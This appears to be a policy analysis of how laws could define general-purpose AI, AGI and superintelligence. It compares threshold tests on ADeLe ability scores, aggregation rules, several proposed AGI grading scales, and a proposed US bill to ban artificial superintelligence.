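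The study also does not fully explain how a human norm would be converted into a threshold. It gives a "human-normed score of 50%" as one example. If this means questions that half of people can answer, it corresponds to level 0.3 on the proposed scale. A threshold of 4.0 on the same scale would require a model to have an even chance of correctly answering questions that one person in 10,000 can answer. Either threshold could be described as competent performance, but they would cover very different sets of models.

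Researchers have begun to collect the human data. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes a follow-up paper by Romero and colleagues that aims to tie ADeLe's levels to the world population, but the post calls that extrapolation too fragile to rely on for now. It instead uses the success rates of pupils aged 13 to 14 on 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test. It estimates that the best language models overtook a pupil at about the top 20 percent mark between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups of abilities it could compare. A norm based on schoolchildren can be measured, but few legislators would regard it as the standard for a general-purpose model.

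### Which of fifteen models would pass

Burden and colleagues tried their method on the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues had tested. They used the original ADeLe scale without human norms, so a score of 4.0 here does not mean that one person in 10,000 could do as well.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Passes at 3.5? | Passes at 4.0? | Passes at 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
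| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | Yes | No | No |
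| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 | No | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 | No | No | No |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 | No | No | No |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | No | No | No |

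(B stands for billion parameters.)

Eight models pass at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5. Lowering the threshold from 3.5 to 3.0 would not change which models pass, because no model has a mean between 2.85 and 3.63.

Burden and colleagues favour 4.0 as a threshold that matches what users and experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example of a model that meets it. But GPT-4o's mean is 3.90, so it falls short. A threshold of 3.75 would correct the mistake, since it would include GPT-4o and still exclude the largest Llama model. The mistake shows that they are looking for a threshold that gives the expected answer for well-known models, so the meaning of "competently" still depends on intuition about those models.

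The thresholds also look high for the law they are meant to apply. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, would not count as general-purpose even at 3.0. Llama 3.2 11B would fail too, although it has 11 billion parameters and recital 98 of the Act treats one billion as a sign of generality. The threshold would have to be 2.30 or lower to include GPT-3.5 Turbo, and at 2.25 it would cover 12 of the 15 models. Burden and colleagues chose the range from 3 to 4 for their experiment to limit the number of models covered, a policy aim that fits the Act's upper tier better than its lower one.

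### Averages and pass counts

An aggregation rule combines a model's four domain scores into one result. Burden and colleagues compare three kinds of average for this purpose. In the arithmetic mean, strength in one domain fully offsets weakness in another. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which makes a low score count for more. The harmonic mean divides four by the sum of the scores' reciprocals and penalises a low score the most.

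Based on the figures in the table, the choice of average does not change the classification of any of the 15 models at the 17 thresholds that Burden and colleagues chart, which run from 1.00 to 5.00 in steps of 0.25. They conclude that the arithmetic mean may be a reasonable choice because it is the simplest.

That conclusion holds only for models with balanced abilities. Consider an invented model that scores 6 in three domains and 1 in the fourth:

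| Rule, with a threshold of 4.0 | Score or passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.75 | General-purpose |
| Geometric mean | 3.83 | Not general-purpose |
| Harmonic mean | 2.67 | Not general-purpose |
| At least three of four domains | 3 passes | General-purpose |
| All four domains | 3 passes | Not general-purpose |

Most of the 15 models come from families that developers built to be broadly useful, so their fairly even profiles are unsurprising. A specialised model would be more likely to have an uneven profile, and a definition of generality must classify such models reliably. A statute should not choose the arithmetic mean simply because it made no difference to these 15 models.

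The last two rows show an alternative to averaging: counting the domains in which a model reaches the threshold. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three out of four, because even very good models have occasional blind spots. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier description of the four domains as a minimum set they think a general-purpose model needs. If all four are necessary, a model that fails one should not qualify.

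The rules can give different results for a model near a threshold, such as GPT-4o. Its mean is 3.90, so at least one of its scores is below 4.0 and it cannot pass in every domain, but it could pass in three of the four. For example, a model with scores of 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 and 3.0 would pass under the three-out-of-four rule, while a model with four scores of 3.9 would have the same mean and fail.

The study is also unclear about how many scores to combine. It splits language into comprehension and expression, and reasoning into logical and quantitative, which turns four domains into six scores. The text refers to four domains in some places and five in another, while the charts of pass counts go up to six. If a regulator took a simple average of all six scores, language and reasoning would each count twice as much as attention or abstraction.

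### A small model above a large one

The test and the EU's compute rule rank some models in opposite orders. DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model passes at 4.0, while Llama 3.1 405B, with 29 times as many parameters, fails. DeepSeek made the smaller model by training an existing one on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

If both models trained on 15 trillion tokens, an assumed figure within the range of the Commission's own examples, the Commission's formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives this comparison:

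| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek R1 distilled, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 14 billion |
| Estimated training compute | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold? | Yes | No |
| Mean ability | 3.73 | 4.13 |
| General-purpose at 4.0? | No | Yes |

The result does not depend much on the assumed number of training tokens. Llama exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP if it is trained on more than about 4.1 trillion tokens, whereas the small model would need about 119 trillion. The estimate leaves out the compute used to generate R1's outputs and train on them, but that would have to be enormous for the small model's total to exceed Llama's.

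With a threshold of 4.0, a regulator would find that Llama is not general-purpose, even though the Act presumes that a general-purpose model with as much compute as Llama has high-impact capabilities. Since the upper tier contains only general-purpose models, neither set of duties would apply to Llama.

Burden and colleagues also plot ability against compute and report that the two generally rise together. However, the markings on their compute axis stop at 10²² FLOP, which is enough to train a model with 405 billion parameters on only about four billion tokens. Developers train models of this kind on more than a hundred times as many tokens, so regulators should not compare the charts with the legal thresholds.

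The small model's lead comes partly from the choice of domains. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models, including distilled ones, gain most in logic, mathematics and abstraction, while knowledge depends mainly on a model's size. The four-domain test measures the abilities in which distilled reasoning models are strong and leaves out those that favor very large models.

The raw results are consistent with this. The distilled model and Llama nearly tied on the full battery, answering 69.8 and 68.3 percent of questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 71.3 percent correctly, although its four-domain mean is lower than the distilled model's. Raw percentages depend on the mix of questions, so they do not prove that GPT-4o is the more general model, but a test that included knowledge might well rank the three differently.

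The comparison is still evidence against using compute to measure ability. The four-domain test detects the distilled model's strong reasoning, which a compute count largely misses, but the test undervalues a large model's knowledge.

### Newer models and later uses

The 15 models are now out of date. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* covers 21 models, including newer ones, and finds that the best have passed level 5 in every group of abilities. It leaves out models from some important developers, notably Anthropic's Claude, so the true frontier may be higher.

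Scores above 5 are less reliable than those below, because the battery contains no question rated above 5 and the evaluator has to extend the curve beyond the last data point. Zhou and colleagues do this by adding an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and giving it half the total weight when fitting the curve. A very strong model's score therefore depends on how often it fails questions well within its ability, and on the assumption that it would fail every question at level 20.

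This matters little for the Act's lower tier, because a model at level 5 or 6 would pass any of the thresholds that Burden and colleagues considered. It would matter if the Commission used the same battery to identify "the most advanced models" for the upper tier, because the battery is least precise at the highest levels.

Burden and colleagues recommend recalibrating the threshold periodically as models improve. Raising it would be hard to justify in a definition of generality, because a model that can do a wide range of tasks competently does not lose that ability when other models improve. Updating the questions is easier to justify, since developers may have trained their models on the old ones.

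The test would need to be extended to cover the Commission's full criterion. The current ADeLe battery contains only text, while the criterion also includes models that generate images or video from text. Burden and colleagues would test each model in the medium it was built for and require competence in only one medium, but someone would first have to write the questions for images and video.

ADeLe has become better established since the study appeared. The journal *Nature* published the method on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Other researchers use the demand ratings in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) to estimate, before a model answers, how likely it is to go wrong. A version of the legal proposal also appeared at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, as *A Framework for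 the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*. Publication in *Nature* makes the measuring procedure more credible, but peer review of ADeLe does not settle whether the proposal's four domains and threshold are the right ones.

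## Scales that grade AI by breadth of cognitive ability

The four-domain test classifies models as either general-purpose or not. Other researchers have proposed scales with more levels, which would let a legislature attach heavier duties to more general models. Some of these scales produce a single score or rank, while others produce a profile with a separate result for each ability.

### The AGI score

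In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed an "AGI score" from 0 to 100 percent. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" (breadth and level of ability) of a well-educated adult. A system that scores 100 percent meets this definition.

The score covers ten abilities adapted from the broad abilities of CHC theory. Each is worth 10 percentage points.

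| Ability | Example task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
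| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

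Each ability is divided into narrower ones, each worth a set number of points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, understanding what other people know 2, planning 1, and working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback 1. GPT-5 scored 7 of the 10 points, with half marks for induction, none for the sorting rule and full marks for the rest.

The definition describes tasks and gives examples rather than setting a fixed list of questions. A person then judges by hand whether an AI system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. Passing the example questions is usually necessary but not sufficient. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect this approach to last longer than an automatic benchmark, since a developer can train a model on published questions but would find it harder to prepare for every version of a task.

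"A Definition of AGI" allows that different people may arrive at different scores, and leaves readers to decide whether a grader was reasonable. That is fine in a scientific debate but awkward in a statute. If a law covered every model with a score of at least 55, a grader who gave GPT-5 one point less for induction and two less for hearing than the paper does would exempt it.

It is also unclear how a real person would score. According to *A Definition of AGI*, 100 percent represents someone who has mastered everything in the test, which is more than having a university degree. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object that existing attempts to measure AGI, including *A Definition of AGI*, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, GPT-5's score of 57 percent does not mean that it outperforms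 57 percent of adults or can do 57 percent of an adult's work.

Both scores are now out of date. In August 2026, the project page of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. By then, newer models had repeatedly set new highs on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-5's row still shows how much a result depends on the formula.

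### GPT-5 under other rules

GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities, each as a percentage of that ability's maximum, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. A law could combine these scores in several ways.

| Aggregation rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest single ability | 0% | 0% |
| Abilities with at least half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
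| Abilities with at least 90 percent | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The geometric mean is 0 because it multiplies the ten results and GPT-5 scores 0 for long-term memory storage. The count of half marks is just as sensitive to wording, because GPT-5 gets them in exactly five of the ten abilities. A statute that required half marks in "at least half" of the abilities would cover GPT-5, but one that required them in "most" would not.

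The choice of average made no difference to the fifteen models in the four-domain test, because their abilities were fairly even across the domains. On this scale, it changes GPT-5's score from more than 50% of the AGI level to zero.

Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the total score could mislead. A system that scored 90 percent but had no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile as well. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest part. That comparison fits a total score rather badly, because strong abilities can make up for weak ones in a sum.

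### A score that penalises imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to repair this without going all the way to a geometric mean. The proposal uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. For ten ability scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀:

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *s*₁₀*ᵖ*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower the exponent, the less a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

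Fourati avoids picking one exponent by averaging over all of them from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ × the area under the curve of AGI*ₚ* between *p* = −1 and *p* = 1

The result is 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5. (Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57, which makes little difference.)

Imbalance is penalised because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs a way to store what is learned. A system that fails completely at one ability may be unable to use its other strengths, and in Fourati's view an average that hides the failure overstates how general the system is.

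This argument is persuasive for people but less certain for AI, because developers can work around a missing ability. Modern models can take in very long texts, so a user can paste in the whole history of a project that the model would not otherwise remember. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and considers them expensive and inadequate for tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. But a legislator has little reason to ignore a workaround that lets a product do the work a law is concerned with.

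Fourati also draws outside evidence from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles, on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent. GPT-5's coherence score of 24 percent is closer to these results than its arithmetic mean of 57 percent is. This is weak support for the coherence score, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard they are, and an easier set could have matched the arithmetic mean instead. ARC-AGI-2 also mainly tests reasoning, in which GPT-5 scored 70 percent.

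A more practical problem arises when one ability's score is close to zero. The geometric and harmonic means are not useful when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, which makes GPT-5's geometric mean 16 percent instead of 0. The table below applies the formula to GPT-5's published scores, changing only the score for memory storage.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
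|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.0% | 0% | about 22% |
| 1% | 57.1% | 39% | about 36% |
| 30% | 60.0% | 54% | about 54% |

(The first row uses a true zero, which is why its coherence score is slightly below Fourati's 24 percent.)

The first percentage point of memory storage adds about 14 points to the coherence score, and the next 29 together add about 18. Crediting GPT-5 with remembering one item out of a hundred would therefore change its legal position more than finding a large improvement in its auditory processing. Any rule that multiplies or divides by ability scores needs very precise measurement of low scores, which scoring by hand does not provide.

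### The case for equal weights

Hendrycks and his co-authors give each ability 10 percent to reward breadth and cover the main areas of cognition. Equal weights are also easy to understand and stop abilities with many benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, from dominating the total. Anyone who proposes unequal weights has to explain why, for example, vision matters more than hearing.

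One objection to equal weights is that they are also a choice, and that the score depends on how the list divides cognition. Some versions of CHC theory treat long-term memory storage and retrieval as one ability. If the AGI score combined them too, it would cover nine abilities and GPT-5 would score 61 percent. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise the score to 66 percent, while doubling the weight of the three memory abilities would lower it to 50 percent. All of these weightings are defensible, and *A Definition of AGI* concedes that its own is one of many possible configurations.

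The weights within each ability are even harder to defend for legal purposes. Planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly each contribute 1 point to the total, but a legislator worried about AI systems that carry out long projects on their own would hardly give the two skills equal weight.

Psychometric statistics that a drafter might use as weights, such as each ability's loading on g, summarise how people differ from one another. They would not measure how much an ability contributes to a machine's usefulness or danger.

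### Levels of AGI

Grading AI by named levels is an older alternative to scoring it as a percentage. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known set of levels in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) says they modelled it on the standard levels of driving automation, which run from a car that assists its driver to one that needs no driver. Each level is meant to have its own measurements, risks and ways for people to work with the system.

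The scale is a grid. Its rows are levels of performance:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable |
| 1, Emerging | Similar to an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

The grid has one column for narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and one for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system is rated Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile on most tasks.

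A scale with only narrow and general columns has no place for a system that is good at many things but falls well short of general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) therefore adds a "Broad" column between the two, for a diverse set of tasks across several domains. Many of the models that a law on general-purpose AI has to classify would probably belong in the Broad column.

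A system's place in the grid depends on percentiles, so the evidence has to include human results for the same tasks. Skilled adults are a more demanding comparison group than the general public. For example, a poor Finnish translation program would outperform most British adults but hardly any professional translators.

The grid's ranks for performance and generality are not independent. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks at which a system reaches a target level of performance, so a higher target makes the same system less general. A model that reached the 50th percentile at 60 percent of tasks and the 90th at only 20 percent would be general at the Competent level but fairly narrow at the Expert level. A statute that used the grid would need to state the performance target before counting the tasks at which a system reaches it.

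### Five degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted finer steps than "narrow" and "general". Their 2025 scale for AI agents (systems that act to achieve goals) has a zero point, for a system that cannot do any task, and five degrees above it:

- **G.1, single speciality:** the system masters one task, such as one game, and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related ones.
- **G.2, task domain mastery:** it masters a set of closely related tasks, such as several board games.
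- **G.3, multiple domains:** it operates successfully in domains that draw on different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work.
- **G.4, majority of domains:** it does so in most domains of human cognitive work.
- **G.5, fully general:** it can do every human cognitive task.

The evidence for placing a system is a description of what it does, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare with these definitions. They set no tests or pass marks. They placed four systems themselves, and graded each on three other properties as well:

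| System | Generality (0–5) | Autonomy (0–5) | Efficacy (0–5) | Goal complexity (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Efficacy is how much a system can affect its surroundings, with effects on the physical world counting for more than effects in a simulation. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the system can pursue, such as one it must break into many smaller goals.

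A profile of all four properties is more informative about risk than a rank for generality alone. Waymo's car, for example, is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but far more able to hurt someone directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use generality mainly to decide what kind of rule a system needs. A specialised system can cause serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to cause problems across the whole economy, so rules for that field may be enough. A general system can spread a fault from one sector to another.

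A regulator could apply the scale in an afternoon, but "operates successfully" could mean almost anything. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both in the third degree, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is plainly the better model. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed the four-domain test at all the thresholds that Burden and colleagues favoured, but ChatGPT-3.5 has "relatively high" generality on this scale. These results are compatible because a model can attempt many kinds of work and do most of them poorly.

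The fourth degree is harder to apply than the third. Two unrelated domains are enough to show that a system works in several, but showing that it works in a majority of domains requires a complete list of them.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

Google DeepMind published the framework by Burnell and colleagues in March 2026. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both this framework and the company's 2023 levels. The new framework focuses on the evidence that the earlier levels would require.

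The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

An evaluation has three stages:

1. The evaluator tests the system on many tasks for each faculty. Developers should not have seen the tasks, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results.
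2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and the same tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, the evaluator calculates what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of uncertainty, and no overall rank. But Burnell and colleagues describe three patterns that a legislator could easily turn into tiers. A system below the human median in one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They chose the 99th percentile over the best human score because the uncertainty of a maximum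 is hard to calculate.

These patterns are stricter than they sound. If people's scores in the ten faculties follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, as is typical of mental tests, only one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. About one in 100,000 is at or above the 99th percentile in all ten. A law that described the second pattern as "the ability of an average adult" would set a standard that most adults do not meet.

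The framework is better designed for legal use than the AGI score, mainly because it requires a human sample, secret questions and independent checks. But it is still a plan, and its published profiles describe three invented systems. Burnell and colleagues also report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To apply the framework today, a regulator would first have to pay for tests that fill those gaps and for a large human study.

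It also evaluates the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how a product's parts work or let outsiders separate them. This is a problem for a law on models. A test of historical knowledge does not measure that knowledge if the system can look up the answers, so the evaluator must decide which tools to allow in each test.

### The OECD's indicators

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025 to help governments follow AI progress. The indicators cover nine areas, including language, problem solving, creativity, vision and the handling of physical objects. Each area has its own scale of five levels, described in words. The top level is performance equivalent to a human's.

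The indicators produce a profile rather than a rank. They include robotics, which the AGI score deliberately leaves out, so a model that only works with text would score low in several areas however well it reasoned. Unlike a statute, the indicators are meant to describe how far AI as a whole has come, so a regulator would need an additional procedure to place one company's model on each scale.

### How an uneven model would fare

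Legislators could take the wording of a statutory tier from any of these scales. For simplicity, the following comparison assumes that every scale divides cognition into the same ten abilities. It uses a hypothetical model that matches a well-educated adult in six of them and has no ability in the other four.

| Scale | Possible statutory tier | Would the tier cover the model? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI score | A score of at least 50 percent | Yes, with 60 percent |
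| Coherence score | A score of at least 50 percent | No, with about 16 percent |
| Levels of AGI | Competent or higher at most tasks | Depends on the tasks |
| Five degrees of generality | G.3 or higher | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's profile | Above the adult median in all ten faculties | No |
| OECD indicators | Level 3 or higher in most areas | Yes |

The third row depends on how many abilities a task requires. If each task needs only one ability and the tasks are spread evenly across abilities, the model can do 60 percent of them. If each task needs two different abilities and all pairs are equally common, the model has both abilities for only 15 of the 45 possible pairs, so it can do one third of the tasks. *A Definition of AGI* notes that complex tasks rarely use only one ability, so the second assumption is probably more realistic, and a model with most of the abilities may be unable to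 do most of the work.

If a legal tier requires every ability, a developer could stay outside it by leaving one undeveloped, such as long-term memory, and letting customers add it afterwards. A tier that requires a minimum average score or a majority of the abilities avoids this problem, but it would put a model with six strong abilities in language and reasoning in the same class as one with six in perception, memory and speed.

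*The Geometry of Benchmarks* sets a minimum for every family of abilities and also requires that a system's results not fall too far when the evaluator changes the tests slightly. The second requirement would rule out a model that had only learned the format of one test.

### Why the tiers are a policy choice

These scales set levels between a narrow skill and general intelligence, but psychologists have not measured where those levels lie. People have all of CHC theory's broad abilities to some degree, and no finding in psychometrics shows that a mind becomes "broad" when it has four of them or "general" when it has eight.

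A legislature that wants tiers has to make at least five decisions for itself: which abilities to include, how much each one counts, which people to compare the model with, what score is high enough, and how to combine the results. Psychological research can measure people's performance for the third decision and inform the first, but it still leaves plenty of freedom in choosing abilities. The AGI score and Google DeepMind's framework both draw on decades of research into human cognition and have ten entries each, but the lists differ considerably. The AGI score has separate entries for speed and mathematics, while the framework instead has separate entries for metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues left speed out of the framework because it depends partly on computer hardware and network connections. Removing speed from the AGI score would raise GPT-5 from 57 to 60 percent.

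The names of the tiers are also a matter of choice. The "AGI" level in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* requires a system to keep improving itself without human help, which no level of the other scales requires. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as a system that can earn $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* rejects this standard because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

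Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by applying different definitions to the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions that measure performance on tasks. It did not hold under definitions built on a profile of abilities, including the AGI score, or under those that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions gave no clear result without data on whether AI was replacing workers. One person chose and applied the definitions, so others might score some of them differently, but the disagreement between the definitions does not depend on fine judgements.

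Aguilera Briones concludes that a public body should also ask who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system has met it, and who may change it. These are sensible questions about the scales here, because Google DeepMind wrote two of them and sells AI systems that a law might use them to classify. That does not make the scales wrong, and the 2026 framework at least calls for independent checks, but a government that adopted either of them should keep the power to revise it. This matters most for countries without frontier developers, which would be adopting a threshold designed elsewhere.

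The right choice depends on what the tier is for. If the law requires a developer to give information to the businesses that build on its model, it is reasonable to count abilities at a modest level, because many businesses will build on even a mediocre model if it has many uses. If the law concerns the replacement of human workers, the model probably has to match skilled adults, not just the general population, and a missing ability matters if the jobs require it.

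Breadth is a poor basis for a tier aimed at catastrophic misuse. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish AGI from "pandemic AI", which can design and produce dangerous new pathogens, and "cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. They note that some such systems may arrive before AGI. A model of either kind could have no long-term memory, no hearing and a low AGI score. A legislature worried about these dangers would do better to test for them directly, whatever the model's tier for general ability.

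## American definitions of superintelligence

Two American texts from September 2026 give "superintelligence" very different meanings. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban it, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Six days after the bill was introduced, President Trump signed an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's new name for all AI. California ties the term "frontier model" to an amount of training compute, but neither the order nor the sponsors' account of the bill does this for superintelligence.

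### The federal definition of AI

Federal law already defines AI but sets no level of capability. Under 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), AI is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The system perceives its surroundings, turns its perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options.

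An ordinary spam filter qualifies under this definition. People give it the objective of separating junk from real mail, it predicts which messages are junk, and it changes a virtual environment by moving them to another folder. A filter that was wrong half the time would also qualify, because it only has to be able to make predictions. It doesn't have to perform more than one task or match a person's performance.

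A definition this wide does little harm in a law that mainly organises research, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, where it originates. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* notes that changing the definition could also have effects elsewhere, including on the CHIPS and Science Act and several research programmes. In a criminal ban, the same definition would make building a spam filter a felony, so a law against superintelligence also has to specify a level of capability.

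If a ban borrowed this definition, a defendant could also argue that the phrase "human-defined objectives" excludes a system that chooses its own goals. The argument is weak, since the system only has to be able to pursue goals that people give it, but a drafter could avoid the dispute by leaving the phrase out.

### What the bill would ban

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would make it illegal to develop or deploy a system that meets either of two tests.

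The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described these tests in two ways, first in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and later in their release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A court would apply the text of the bill, not a summary, but the differences between the two descriptions show how much a few words can matter.

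| | Early September summary | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| First test: level | "match or exceed" human cognitive performance | "exceeds" it |
| First test: breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| First test: modified systems | Covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the level | Not mentioned |
| Second test | Can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | Can "destroy or disempower humanity" |
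| Second test: example | "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | "overthrowing the federal government" |

Suppose a regulator divides cognitive work into 20 domains, and a model does better than people in nine, equally well in four and worse in seven. The earlier wording covers this model because it matches or exceeds people in 13 domains, which is surely a broad range, but the later wording does not, because the model exceeds people in only nine, less than half.

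The word "match" also makes the bill broader than its title suggests. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" generally refers to theoretical AI that surpasses even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. A ban on systems that match human performance would therefore cover AGI too.

### Which humans, and in which domains

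Both versions compare AI with humans and leave open which humans. Consider an invented model that a regulator has tested in ten fields, including law, medicine and programming:

| Comparison group | Fields in which the model does better | Does it exceed humans in most fields? |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 10 | Yes |
| Median practitioner of each field | 7 | Yes |
| Practitioner at the 99th percentile | 3 | No |
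| Best person in each field | 1 | No |

The first row sets a low bar, because most adults have never studied law or medicine. At the other extreme, "human performance" could mean what people achieve together, since hospitals and research institutes can do things that no individual can. Sanders told the Associated Press that he feared a system "smarter than human beings" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), a phrase that would fit any row of the table.

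Applying the phrase "most domains" requires a complete list of domains. A model that excels at mathematics would excel in three domains instead of one if the list separated algebra, geometry and statistics. The earlier wording, "domains or tasks", is looser still, because a prosecutor could choose whichever list made the model meet the definition. Researchers have proposed scales of cognitive ability that could supply a list, but the scales differ in which domains they include.

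A court would also need results on the same tasks for the model and the chosen group of people. A developer cannot get these results until it has a model to test. Because the bill would ban development as well as deployment, a company could learn from its own tests that it had already built something illegal.

The bill partly addresses this. According to Roll Call, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write rules requiring companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. A reviewer could reject a plan that looked likely to produce a banned system, but the decision would rest on an uncertain forecast.

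### Whether current models already qualify

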